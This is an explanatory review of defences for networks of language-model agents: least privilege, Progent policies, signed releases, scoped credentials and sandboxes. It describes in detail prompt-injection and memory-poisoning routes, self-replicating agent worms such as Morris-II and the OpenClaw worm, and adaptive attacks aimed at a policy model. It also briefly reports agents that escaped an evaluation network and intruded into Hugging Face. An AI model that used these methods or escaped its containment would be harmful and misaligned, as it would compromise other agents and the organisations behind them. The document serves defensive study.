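# External Enforcement in Networks of Language-Model Agents: Least Privilege, Signed Releases, Memory-Write Checks and Typed Messages

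## Agent fleets, shared memory and how one compromise spreads

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a task, requests an action such as opening an email or running a command, reads the result, and continues until the task is done. Organisations now run many agents side by side in groups called fleets, whose agents often share memory, exchange messages and hold credentials (passwords and keys to other systems). An attacker who gains control of one agent can try to reach the others through whatever they share, a risk that a lone chatbot doesn't pose.

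One approach is external enforcement, which puts checks in ordinary software around the models, where nothing a model writes can change them. Least privilege gives each agent only the permissions its current task needs. A signed release lets a machine verify cryptographically who published a model, prompt or tool and that nobody has altered it since. With mediated memory writes, software checks the origin and type of anything an agent tries to store permanently. A typed message firewall passes only predefined fields with validated values from one agent to another. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026), an August preprint from the RIKEN computing centre in Kobe, includes all four in its description of a hardened fleet, together with backups and logs that the agents cannot alter.

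### A fleet of three agents

The model reaches mailboxes and servers only through the harness, the software around it that assembles the prompt, loads memory, holds the credentials and executes tool calls. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a function and its arguments. If a user asks an agent to answer yesterday's mail, the harness sends the model the request, standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model writes a call to the mail-reading tool, and the harness runs it and adds the emails to the text. The model then reads the full text again and writes the next call. Everything the model works from, including the user's request and emails from strangers, arrives in one stream of text.

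That text disappears when the session ends, so harnesses also keep notes, summaries, configuration files and records of past tasks as lasting memory, which they load into later sessions. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) lists retained memory and coordination with other agents among the features that separate agents from plain models, and argues that each such feature also gives attackers more opportunities.

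Take a software company with three agents. The reader agent handles incoming email; it can draft replies and write notes. The coding agent edits the company's repositories and runs tests. The cloud-administration agent creates and deletes servers, storage and backups. All three use one memory store, so that a customer complaint which the reader agent noted on Monday is there when the coding agent starts on the bug on Tuesday. They also send each other messages. (The company is invented, though Matsuoka's own illustration is close to it: one organisation with agents on developer laptops, build servers and cloud tasks, some able only to draft text and others holding powerful credentials.)

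Outsiders can't talk to the cloud-administration agent directly, but anyone can email the company. If a stranger's email leads the reader agent to save a false note about which storage is obsolete, and the cloud-administration agent loads that note the following week during a cleanup, the stranger has in effect given an order to the company's most powerful agent. This requires no software bug, because the agents are reading mail, taking notes and consulting notes as the company intended.

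### Prompt injection, and why refusal is not a boundary

Prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces it to language models working directly on text, with no formal means of telling instructions from data. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure "instruction boundary collapse". A database can prevent a customer's surname from running as a command by keeping commands and values in separate slots, but a prompt has no such slots.

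Training models to ignore planted instructions helps, and researchers often measure how much with AgentDojo, a test that Debenedetti and colleagues built. It simulates four settings (an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank), gives an agent a user's task and hides an attacker's instruction in data the agent will encounter during the task. The first version had 97 user tasks. Pairing each with the attacker goals for its setting gave 629 security cases, of which 240 came from the office suite's 40 tasks and 6 goals. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number of pairings at over 900. After each run, fixed code checks the simulated environment for effects such as a money transfer or a sent email. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool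 the judge too.

Such a test produces three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it still solves the user's task and causes no harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate means little without the utility figures, because an agent that refuses all work scores zero. It also depends on which attacks are used. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that it is easy to build a defence that stops any one known attack but fails against an attacker who adapts, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. The models they tested in 2024 are now outdated. The benchmark measures whether an attacker can hijack an agent during one task, but not what happens to the next agent in the network.

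Released models vary widely in how often they try to follow malicious instructions planted in text. Matsuoka cites an evaluation derived from AgentDojo by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When planted text told it to, an agent running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 tried to steal credentials in 37% of the applicable runs, send phishing messages in 48% and fetch malware in 49%. Configurations of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 averaged 4%, 3% and 4% for the same three tasks. The evaluators counted attempts even when the tools failed to complete them, and did not adapt their attacks to each model.

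If every malicious email had an independent 4% chance of working, an attacker who sent 50 would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to three attempts per target. Against agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% overall, where three independent attempts would have given 90%. Against GLM-5 it rose only from 48% to 56%. Repetition therefore helps the attacker less than the simple formula predicts, though it raised the success rate against all five models tested.

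The deeper problem is that the model decides whether to refuse from the same stream of text the attacker writes into. The attacker can therefore try to persuade it not to refuse, which is impossible with a lock. Training a model to refuse is worthwhile because it reduces the number of successful attacks, but no one can use it to identify a set of actions that the agent will never take.

### Checks that the model cannot argue with

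Operating-system designers faced an older version of this problem. Any program might contain bugs or hostile code, so they could not rely on programs to limit their own access to files. They put a small trusted component, called a reference monitor, between programs and files to grant or deny each request. This works if programs cannot tamper with the monitor, every request goes through it, and it is small enough for people to verify. Matsuoka applies the term to agents, where a malicious rule may sit in a model's weights, its memory or its harness settings. A monitor that enforces policy independently can still deny the resulting action.

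An external checkpoint is a check on an action, memory write, message or release, made by software that the model cannot change or persuade. Complete mediation is the requirement that every relevant action pass through the checkpoint. In the three-agent company, a checkpoint on the cloud-administration agent might reject any call to its storage tool that deletes a backup. But if the agent can also open a command shell in which the same cloud key works, it can delete the backup from there, and the rule does not protect the backup.

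Matsuoka states the point formally. Write k for the set of permissions an agent holds and R(k) for everything it can bring about with them, with the rest of the system fixed. One would like to say that taking permissions away can only shrink what the agent can do:

if k′ ⊆ k, then R(k′) ⊆ R(k).

According to Matsuoka, this holds only if mediation is complete and independent. A list of permissions in the prompt does not qualify, because the model itself interprets it. Removing "delete storage" from the list only changes the text the model reads, and the harness will still execute the call if the model outputs it.

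### Three routes to many agents

A compromise can reach a whole fleet in more than one way, and Matsuoka separates three.

In the first, a bad release goes to every agent. Suppose the company installs the same skill (a package of instructions and code that extends an agent) on all of its agents, and the skill contains a dormant rule. The agents behave normally for months, until a message that reaches all of them triggers the rule.

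In the second route, the software is clean when deployed, and an attacker later gets a lasting rule into the shared memory or configuration, for instance through an email that the reader agent summarises into a note. Every agent that loads the note also loads the rule, and a later document or email activates it. The message that plants the rule and the one that activates it can each look harmless on their own, and different people can send them.

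On the third route, an infected agent sends a peer a message or file that infects it, and that peer then infects others the same way. This is a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, except that here the copying happens through what the agents read and write. The first two routes don't depend on this kind of copying, which can itself begin without a malicious original release.

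The separation matters for defence because a control that closes one route can leave the others wide open. Scanning every release does nothing about a note that an email planted afterwards. Replacing the model with a fresh copy leaves the note in the store. Blocking messages between agents stops a worm that travels by message, while a bad skill reaches all three agents from the publisher directly. (Matsuoka works out which combinations of controls close every route with cut sets, a tool from the study of how systems fail.)

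A compromise spreads when more agents carry it, and it escalates when it gains more authority. A thousand infected reader agents that can only draft replies would be embarrassing and probably expensive to clean up, but they could not delete a server, as a single infected cloud-administration agent could. In Matsuoka's comparison of deployments, a local chat model without tools may hold a malicious rule and even receive its trigger, but the worst result is bad text. An agent in a disposable workspace can wreck that workspace. A networked fleet with shared memory, broad tools and common credentials leaves all three routes open and exposes real targets to attack.

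An agent with no dangerous permissions can still pass on an infection, so blocking a harmful command at one agent may not stop the infection from spreading to another with more powerful credentials. Chu describes a similar case, in which the compromise of one sub-agent spreads through the trust between peers to the whole pipeline. The survey lists this among "production incidents" but describes it as something that can happen and gives no date or victim, so it is safer to read it as a scenario.

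Matsuoka found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of an attack that went all the way from a dormant rule to destruction across a fleet. The closest real incident to a compound attack by agents was the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, by OpenAI agents that had escaped from an evaluation network. It involved neither a dormant implant nor a self-replicating worm. The evidence for the third route comes from laboratory work.

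### Two laboratory worms

The first well-known demonstration of a compromise spreading between agents was Morris-II, named after the internet worm of 1988. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes its use against email assistants that rely on retrieval-augmented generation. These assistants store past emails in a searchable database and, when drafting a new one, add the most similar old emails to the prompt as background. The paper lists four conditions that make an application vulnerable: it accepts input from users, routinely adds incoming data to its database, can exchange messages with other copies of itself, and uses retrieved data to write those messages. When all four hold, one malicious email can spread from assistant to assistant. The first assistant stores the email, and a later request retrieves it. The model then copies the planted instructions into the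 new draft, which the recipient's assistant stores in turn.

Cohen and colleagues tested this on 2,000 real emails from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose mail is public, using an email client they wrote themselves. A trial succeeded only if the database returned the malicious email, the model reproduced its instructions word for word, and the model also added private details from the victim's other mail. With 20 emails as background, the attack succeeded in about one draft in five when the assistant replied to a message or expanded a user's text. It succeeded less often when the assistant drafted from a subject line alone. Retrieval was a serious obstacle to the attack. At one setting, the database returned the malicious email 77% of the time if it opened with an encyclopaedia paragraph about Enron, and about 20% if it opened with a friendly greeting.

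A second test passed the text through a chain of 20 employees. Copying together with data theft succeeded more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh hop, then fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth, depending on how many emails the model had to read. The test assumed the text would be retrieved at every hop, so it shows how well the text survives copying, not how far the worm would spread in a real company. The models were from 2024, mainly Gemini 1.5 Flash.

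Morris-II spread without escalating. Ordinary code in the email program, rather than the model, set the recipient's address, and no text in the prompt could change it. The stolen details therefore went to whomever the victim was writing to, never back to the attacker. Cohen and colleagues had not set this up as a defence, but it limited the damage.

Cohen and colleagues built a defence called the Virtual Donkey, which compares each draft with the emails that went into it and warns the user if the overlap looks like self-copying. On their test data it caught every instance and raised a false alarm on about one harmless email in 66. It did less well on a different collection of emails, and they did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked. That is a big gap, because the detector depends on near-verbatim copying. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a later study of several agent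 frameworks, describes payloads that survive when an agent summarises them, and an attacker who needs only the gist to survive has little reason to leave matching text. Cohen and colleagues also discuss storing only mail from known senders, or mail that the user has answered. This would directly target the second of their four conditions but leave the assistant less well informed, and they report no test of it.

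Zhang and colleagues moved from a home-made client to OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework with more than 40,000 active instances by the project's own count in April 2026. Each OpenClaw agent keeps text files on disk that set out its personality, operating rules and start-up tasks. The harness loads these files into the prompt at the start of every session without checking who wrote them. An infection required an agent that could read material from a shared channel, edit its own start-up file and post where other agents would see it. The default configuration allowed all three. The attacker needed only an ordinary member's access to the channel and, for some variants, a web page or a skill on the public marketplace.

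Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials on an isolated testbed, across five models, three ways of delivering the worm and three payloads. A trial counted as a success only if the target wrote the worm into its start-up file, executed the payload after a restart and then passed the worm on during routine conversation. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, ranging from 40% for agents on Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Delivery by malicious skill succeeded most often, at 82%. They describe infection by a single message, which slightly overstates the result, since each attempt could run to eight conversational turns. The worm stayed in the start-up file through five restarts in all 90 trials where they checked. In chains capped at five hops, the skill version travelled 4.8 hops on average and the web version 4.1. The version that agents had to repeat in their own words averaged 3.0, because the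 wording grew vaguer with each retelling.

They then tried three kinds of defence on four of the models. Written warnings in the agent's own files, taken from real community templates, lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%. Adding a rule that outside content is data brought it to 53%, and adding an explicit ban on editing the start-up files brought it to 37%. The defences commonly failed because the model read the warning and the worm in the same file and gave them equal weight.

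The other two defences act outside the model. One restricts the command shell to a short list of harmless commands, or turns it off. The other runs all the agent's tools in a sandbox, a sealed container whose contents are deleted when the session ends.

| Stage of infection | No added control | Shell restriction | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm enters the start-up file | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Payload runs after restart | 71% | 0% | 0% |
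| Agent passes the worm on | 76% | 70% | 0% |
| All three | 65% | 0% | 0% |

Only the sandbox stopped the worm from spreading, although the two controls look equally good in the bottom row. Shell restriction stopped the payload, but the worm kept spreading at nearly its old rate, leaving agents that Zhang and colleagues call asymptomatic carriers. Mediation was incomplete because OpenClaw's agents write files through an interface separate from the shell, so restricting the shell did not stop the worm from saving a lasting copy of itself. An operator who watched only for harmful commands would have concluded that the fleet was clean. The sandbox also caught the file write, which left no lasting copy for the later stages to use. There were only five trials per model for each combination of delivery and payload, but the sandbox's zero follows from how the container works, so more trials would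 not change it unless something broke out of the container.

Almost nobody seems to use OpenClaw's sandbox. Among 82 OpenClaw configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could parse from public repositories, none had the sandbox turned on and three restricted the shell. Fifty-one required authentication at the gateway, which controls who may call the agent but does not stop a malicious message inside an open session. The pattern is concerning, but many of these files are templates or backups, so they are weak evidence about live systems.

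The worm also worked on Hermes Agent, a separate framework that scans skills for suspicious patterns before installing them. The scanner blocked the original payloads every time, but reworded versions passed with no findings, and the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials. The rates would probably be lower outside the laboratory because, as Zhang and colleagues note, real channels are full of other traffic and a person might notice one agent asking another to edit its configuration.

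Their agents shared only a message channel, with no common files or memory, which limits how far the sandbox result applies to the three-agent company. Putting each agent in a container would protect its start-up file but not the shared store, which has to sit outside the containers because it must persist after each session ends. A note that the reader agent writes there on Monday is still there on Tuesday, and the agents that load it may have far more privileged credentials than the reader.

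## Least privilege at the tool call: Progent

The harm such a note can do depends on what the agents that load it are permitted to do. If the cloud-administration agent's task that day is to list idle servers, it doesn't need permission to delete storage, and without that permission a false note about obsolete storage cannot cause it to delete any. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes a 1975 statement of this principle by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who wrote that programs and users should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They added that the default should be no access. Coding agents routinely reverse that default, since they inherit the operator's files, credentials and network connection on installation and then read text from strangers.

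An agent's privileges include more than the list of tools it can use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes that list from the values the agent may pass to each tool, such as a recipient, a file path or an amount. These values matter because the useful call and the harmful call often go to the same tool. In an example from AgentDojo's bank that Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) use in *Ajar*, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The correct call changes standing order 7 to 1,200, but text planted in the notice asks the agent to change standing order 6 and make the attacker's account the new recipient. A filter that checks only tool names must allow both calls or block both. Ordinary agent software works in roughly this way. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks,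 which all controlled the tools an agent could see but did not check argument values by default.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks both the tool and its arguments before every call. The current version of the paper differs substantially from the first, which had no formal check on changes to the rules and reported different test results.

### Rules over tools and arguments

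A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and may add a condition on the arguments, for example that an amount stays under a limit or that a recipient is on a list. Progent wraps the agent's tools in ordinary code that intercepts each call from the model before it reaches the tool. The wrapper finds the rules for that tool and checks their conditions against the call's arguments. It starts with the forbid rules and blocks the call if any of them applies. Otherwise, it runs the call if an allow rule matches and blocks it if none does.

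Suppose a tool has allow rules with conditions a₁ to aₘ and forbid rules with conditions f₁ to fₙ. A call with arguments x goes through exactly when

A(x) = (a₁(x) or … or aₘ(x)) and not (f₁(x) or … or fₙ(x))

is true. If a tool has no allow rule, the first bracket is false for every x and the agent cannot use the tool at all. No language model takes part in the decision, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same answer.

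The paper's example involves a to-do email, a Slack message and an attacker who wants the contents of the inbox. In simplified form, the relevant rules might read:

- allow reading email
- allow sending a Slack message when the recipient is one named colleague

The agent requests the to-do email. The wrapper finds an allow rule without conditions and runs the call. Next, the agent requests a Slack message to the colleague. The wrapper checks that the recipient matches the name in the rule and sends the message. Then planted text leads the agent to request a call that would send the inbox to an outsider. The wrapper blocks this call whichever tool the agent uses, because no rule allows a mail-sending tool and the Slack rule doesn't allow that recipient.

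At no point does Progent try to determine whether the email was malicious. The attacker may have fooled the model completely, and the call still fails. The wrapper sends back a message that the call was blocked, so the agent can carry on with the user's task. (The first version of the paper also let the author of a rule choose to stop the agent or ask the user instead.)

### Who writes the rules

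Developers can write such rules by hand, but writing a new set for every request would be tedious, so Progent has a language model write them. Before the agent starts work, this policy model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It returns a list of the tools the task needs, with restrictions on their arguments. The policy model has not yet seen any emails, web pages or files, so an outsider has had no chance to influence it. Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest.

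The user's request often contains too little information for a tight policy. If the user says only "do what's on my to-do list", the request doesn't show that one item is a Slack message to a particular colleague. The policy model can leave Slack out, in which case the task fails, or allow messages to anyone, which an attacker could exploit. Progent therefore revises the policy as the agent learns more. After a tool call, the policy model first uses the request, the tools and the call to decide whether the result could justify a change. It doesn't receive the result at this stage, so text planted there cannot influence the decision. If a change could be justified, the policy model then receives the result and writes a new policy.

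That second step exposes the policy model to planted text. An email could include the line "also allow messages to this address", and the model might comply. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) argues that the earlier design still depended on a language model to filter out malicious instructions, and that a separate model should evaluate updates in isolation. Shi and colleagues have since added a check that uses no language model.

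### Narrowing and expansion

The check uses an SMT solver, a program that takes a set of logical conditions and determines whether any values satisfy all of them at once. (SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, where the theories cover things like arithmetic and text strings.) Call the old test for a tool A and the new one A′. The solver has to find arguments x for which

A′(x) and not A(x)

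holds, that is, a call which the new policy would allow and the old one would have blocked. If no such call exists for any tool, the new set of allowed calls lies entirely within the old one. The update is a narrowing, and Progent applies it automatically. If there is even one such call, the update is an expansion and needs approval.

Some changes to the rules for a payment tool show where the line falls:

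| Old rule allows | New rule allows | A newly allowed call | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to anyone | Payments to account A | None | Narrowing |
| Up to 100 to account A | Up to 50 to account A | None | Narrowing |
| Up to 100 to account A | Up to 150 to account A | 120 to account A | Expansion |
| Payments to account A | Payments to account B | Any payment to B | Expansion |

The last row is an expansion even though each rule allows only one account, because the solver compares which calls the rules allow, not how many. An update that removes nine permissions and adds one would also need approval.

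Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement: without approval, the set of actions open to the agent can only shrink. If S₀ is the set of calls that the initial policy allows and S₁, S₂ and so on are the sets after each update, then as long as nobody approves an expansion,

Sₙ ⊆ … ⊆ S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀.

This holds even if an attacker has completely fooled the policy model, because a manipulated update that widens the policy still shows up as an expansion. It improves on a defence that only asks a model to be careful. But like Matsuoka's rule about removing permissions, it assumes that every relevant call passes through the wrapper.

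### What the guarantee leaves open

Monotonic confinement limits how the policy can change, but doesn't guarantee that S₀ was a good starting point. If the policy model initially allows payments to anyone, an attacker can pay anyone too. *The Same Zero* (2026), which sorts agent defences by the kind of guarantee behind them, draws the same distinction between the confinement, which is backed by a theorem, and the gate, which is still only a permission policy that somebody designed.

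Initial policies may set the wrong permissions. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes AuthBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can work out the permissions a task needs before it begins. Frontier models withheld some permissions that tasks needed and granted others that were unnecessary. A missing permission is soon noticed because the task fails, but an unnecessary one goes unnoticed until an attacker uses it.

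Attack success rates don't show how much unnecessary privilege a policy leaves open. If a policy would have allowed an attacker's payment but the model happened not to request it, the benchmark records no successful attack. Sharma and colleagues built Ajar to test defences directly on calls that the agent never made. They weight each unnecessary call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible read up to 27 for an irreversible action that touches money or another person, and measure what share of the total weight the defence would allow. If there are ten unnecessary calls, nine reversible reads and one irreversible payment, a policy that blocks all the reads but allows the payment stops 90% of the calls but allows 27/(9 + 27), or 75%, of the weighted harm. A policy that blocks only the payment allows 25%. They found that five defences, including Progent, left widely different amounts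 of privilege open, and that nobody could have worked out those amounts from the attack success rates and utility scores.

A narrowing can also be malicious. In an example from the first version of the paper, a user asks a banking agent to pay Apple on the basis of past transactions. The initial policy allows payments to any account because the agent has not yet looked up Apple's account number. After the lookup, the policy narrows to that account alone. The lookup tool in the example is trusted, but if an attacker controlled its output, the policy model might restrict payments to the attacker's account. The solver would still classify this as a narrowing, since payments to one account are a subset of payments to any account, and Progent would apply the change without asking anyone. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the task could try to cause narrowings that remove the tools it needs.

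Shi and colleagues accept that a person who mistakenly approves an expansion can undermine Progent's guarantees. The approval adds the newly allowed calls to the permitted set, and the guarantee then applies to that larger set. People who see many requests may get used to approving them without reading, so the share of updates that Progent can handle without a person matters for security as well as convenience. In their tests, expansions made up 6% of updates. At that rate, a fleet that generated 1,000 updates a day would produce about 60 approval requests, compared with 1,000 if every update needed approval.

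### Generic policies

Progent has generic policies for rules that should hold whatever the task is. Developers and end users write them by hand, and the policy model's updates don't change them. In the three-agent company, the obvious generic policy would forbid the cloud-administration agent from deleting backups. A generic policy is the best remedy for a poor first policy because it doesn't depend on the policy model's output.

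When a generic rule and a task-specific rule conflict, the order in which the wrapper considers them decides the outcome. In the first version of the paper, every rule had a priority number. The wrapper considered higher-priority rules first and, among rules of equal priority, put forbid rules before allow rules. A developer's highest-priority ban on deleting backups therefore overrode any permission the policy model might write. Without that order, one bad update could cancel the ban.

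Generic permissions need more care than bans. A call has to match only one allow rule, so if a developer has allowed the agent to read any file, the policy model cannot tighten this by adding a stricter allow rule. In their first AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues globally allowed the read-only tools that agents often use to gather information. This is convenient, and reading changes nothing in the outside world. But reading is also how planted text gets into the prompt, and Shi and colleagues warn that a read-only tool becomes high-risk when it opens health records or other private data.

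An agent that answers questions about electronic health records retrieves examples of past work from a knowledge base. An attacker who poisons those examples can get the agent to call a function that deletes the database instead of loading it. Ordinary users never need the delete function, and in the first version of the paper, a single generic rule forbidding it reduced the attack success rate to 0%. The rule did not remove the poisoned examples, which would stay in the knowledge base for any other agent to retrieve. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' shell restriction stopped the worm's payload but left the worm in the start-up file.

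### Tests on AgentDojo and ASB

In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as both the agent and the policy model. They approved every expansion automatically, so the results don't depend on human decisions, and the setting is harder than the intended use. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0%. On ASB (Agent Security Bench), where an attacker can also add a malicious tool to the agent's tools, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility was largely preserved on both benchmarks.

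To separate the contributions of the parts, they compared four settings on AgentDojo:

| Setting | What happens to an expansion | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 39.9% |
| Updates disabled | The initial policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Auto-approve | Progent applies it | 1.0% |
| Auto-deny | Progent rejects it | Slightly below auto-approve |
| Manual approval | A security-conscious user decides | 0% |

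Most of the protection comes from the first policy, which the policy model writes before it reads anything an attacker could have tampered with. Many AgentDojo requests state their goal clearly, so a policy based on the request alone excludes most of what an attacker would want. This step is likely to protect a fleet less if its requests are vaguer. Allowing policy updates, even with automatic approval, lowers the attack success rate further, presumably because the updates that narrow the policy remove more of the attacker's options than the updates that expand it add.

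The 1.0% figure measures how well GPT-4o writes policies and resists planted text while doing so. It doesn't test the guarantee, because when every expansion is approved, the solver labels each update but stops none of them. The auto-deny setting tests confinement itself and had the lowest rate of the fully automatic settings, but an agent that can never gain a permission will fail some tasks that it could finish under auto-approve.

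Shi and colleagues got the 0% for manual approval by assuming a user with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments without a restriction on the recipient and would reject any expansion that added a malicious address. The result shows that the remaining attacks all needed a permission that an alert person could have refused, but it is little evidence of how often a busy person would refuse it.

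They also made two changes to the benchmark. They left out two attacker goals in the travel setting in which planted text tries to make the agent prefer a different, legitimate hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel's information could falsify it, which would deceive a human reader too. This is reasonable, but it excludes attacks that need no forbidden call, which Progent isn't built to stop. For one attacker goal in the Slack setting, AgentDojo counted an attempted call as a success even when the defence had blocked it, so they checked those runs by hand and corrected the results.

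With GPT-4o as the agent, the attack success rate varied with the model that wrote the policies, but it stayed below 5% and fell to 1% with the best one. Other tests kept GPT-4o as the policy model and varied the agent. Progent cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 4.8% to 0.3% for Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained specifically to resist prompt injection. Progent therefore stopped more than 90% of the attacks that had got past each model's own training, so the two kinds of defence are worth combining.

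### An attacker who goes after the policy

An attacker who knows how Progent works will target its policy updates. Shi and colleagues tested three such attacks, with a simulated user who approved every policy expansion. The first planted text addressed to the policy model, telling it to allow all tools if its instructions concerned a policy update. The second added a line to the ordinary injection, reminding the model to update the policy to permit whatever the attack needed. The third used AgentVigil, an automated tool that searches for injections that work.

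All three raised the attack success rate only slightly. In the first version of the paper, which had no solver check, attacks on the policy model raised the rate from 2.2% to 4.0%. The likely reason is that the attacker has to get the policy model to allow a call and then get the agent to make it. This is encouraging for users who approve without looking, and it answers part of the objection from Villa and colleagues. But these users still depend on the policy model's judgments. The people who built the defence also ran the attacks, so independent tests carry more weight.

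### One coordinator and six sub-agents

Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on a group of agents. They first moved AgentDojo's tools onto servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so that real agent products could use them. They then used AutoGen, a framework for building groups of agents, to set up a coordinator and six specialists. One specialist managed the user's profile and passwords, and the others handled office work, Slack, banking, travel and the web.

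Without Progent, the group solved slightly fewer tasks than a single agent and was compromised by slightly fewer attacks. Shi and colleagues suggest that dividing the work makes coordination harder but also limits how far an attack can spread. With Progent, utility stayed about the same, and more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it failed.

This experiment is the closest to a fleet, but it still differs considerably from one because all seven agents worked for one user under a single policy. The paper also describes giving each agent its own policy when agents have different owners or very different permissions, which would suit the three-agent company much better. If one policy covered all three of its agents and a task needed the cloud-administration agent to delete a server, the policy alone would not stop the reader agent from making the same call if that agent could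 reach the tool. The test also measured attacks during a task, as AgentDojo always does, so it does not show whether something planted on Monday would reach another agent on Tuesday.

Progent's first policy is safe from outsiders because it comes from an honest user's request, but in a fleet where each agent has its own policy, the request often comes from another agent. Suppose the reader agent has picked up an attacker's instruction and asks the cloud-administration agent to delete old storage. If Progent treats that message as the user's request, the policy model will correctly infer that the task requires deleting storage and write a rule to allow it. Because the rule is part of the first policy and not an expansion of it, nobody is asked to approve it. A generic ban on deleting storage would still block the deletion. Without one, the cloud-administration agent needs a way to identify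 whose request it is acting on.

### Calls that Progent allows or never sees

Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs. If the user asks for the best hotel and the agent has permission to book any hotel, an attacker can change the booking by planting praise for one of them, without breaking a rule. The rule in the Slack example fixes the recipient but doesn't restrict the text. An injected agent could paste emails from the inbox into a message to the permitted colleague, and if that colleague were another agent, the message could also carry the attacker's instructions. A rule could also restrict the text, but such rules are much better at checking specific values, such as account numbers, than at judging the content of a paragraph.

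Progent also can't prevent harm that consists only of text. If an agent gives its user false medical advice or a misleading summary of a contract, it has made no tool call that a rule could block. The current rules don't work for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking either, because an instruction to click at a certain point doesn't show what the click will do. Shi and colleagues suggest that future policies might confine clicks to a region of the screen.

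Which tools Progent covers depends on how an organisation installs it. In library mode, a developer can wrap every tool, including built-in ones, by adding a few lines to the agent's code. Proxy mode requires no change to the agent. The user routes the agent's connections to the model and to its MCP servers through Progent, which works even with some closed products. Shi and colleagues tested the library with two frameworks, LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and the proxy with OpenHands, a coding agent. The attack success rate was around 1% in each case.

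However, a proxy can check only the calls that pass through it. If an agent has a built-in file editor or command shell that doesn't use MCP, its calls never reach the proxy. The worm got past OpenClaw's shell restriction through the same gap. Testing with AgentDojo's tools could not expose it here because Shi and colleagues had put them all on MCP servers. Rules about tool calls can't restrict a shell whose calls are never checked, so the protection has to come from the credential the shell uses or the container it runs in.

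## Separate identities, scoped credentials and sandboxes for each agent

When an agent deletes storage from a shell, the cloud provider receives a request signed with an account's credential. The request doesn't show which agent wrote the command or which rules the harness applied, so the provider can check only what the account is allowed to do. If all three agents in the company share one service account (an account for software instead of a person), that account needs every permission that any of them needs. Suppose the reader agent needs 4 permissions, the coding agent 6 and the cloud-administration agent 10, with no overlap. The shared account then has 20, so an attacker who gets a shell on the reader agent's machine gets 20 permissions instead of 4. The provider's log also shows the same account name whichever agent acted.

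Direct network access causes a similar problem. Silverlock points out in *The Agent Access Model* that checking every tool call doesn't contain an agent that can still open its own internet connection. Organisations therefore also set limits beneath the tool call, in the account, the credential, the file system and the network.

### Credentials that the model never holds

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from any employee's. The identity should record the software that makes up the agent, the running copy and the task, and often the client and session. The provider can then grant three accounts 4, 6 and 10 permissions respectively.

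The cloud-administration agent would still have all ten permissions when it only needs to list servers, so the guide also ties credentials to tasks. When someone gives an agent a task, the organisation issues a token that records who asked and what the task allows. The harness exchanges the token for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one kind of action.

In Silverlock's design, a separate service called a broker makes this exchange. The broker ties the credential to a cryptographic key held by the harness, and every request must carry proof of that key, so a stolen credential is useless by itself. The model never receives the key, and planted text cannot make it print something it has never seen. Planted text can still make it request a harmful action that the credential allows. There is also a gap in the standard form of proof, which covers a request's method and web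 address but not its contents. The harness has to check the complete request and then send exactly what it checked. (Cloudflare, which sells network security services, published the design as a proposal, without test results.)

Short-lived permissions are inconvenient for recurring work. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes granting each permission only when a task needs it and revoking it right afterwards. The brief treats this approach as an open research question, partly because people value agents for jobs such as updating a calendar every day.

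### Read-only files and closed networks

A container can reach only the directories that its operator attaches to it, or "mounts". If the operator mounts a directory read-only, the operating system rejects every attempt to write there, whether from a file editor or a shell. A coding agent that reviews a change can work with a read-only copy of the repository. The first stage of the OpenClaw worm had to edit a start-up file, so making that file read-only would have blocked it.

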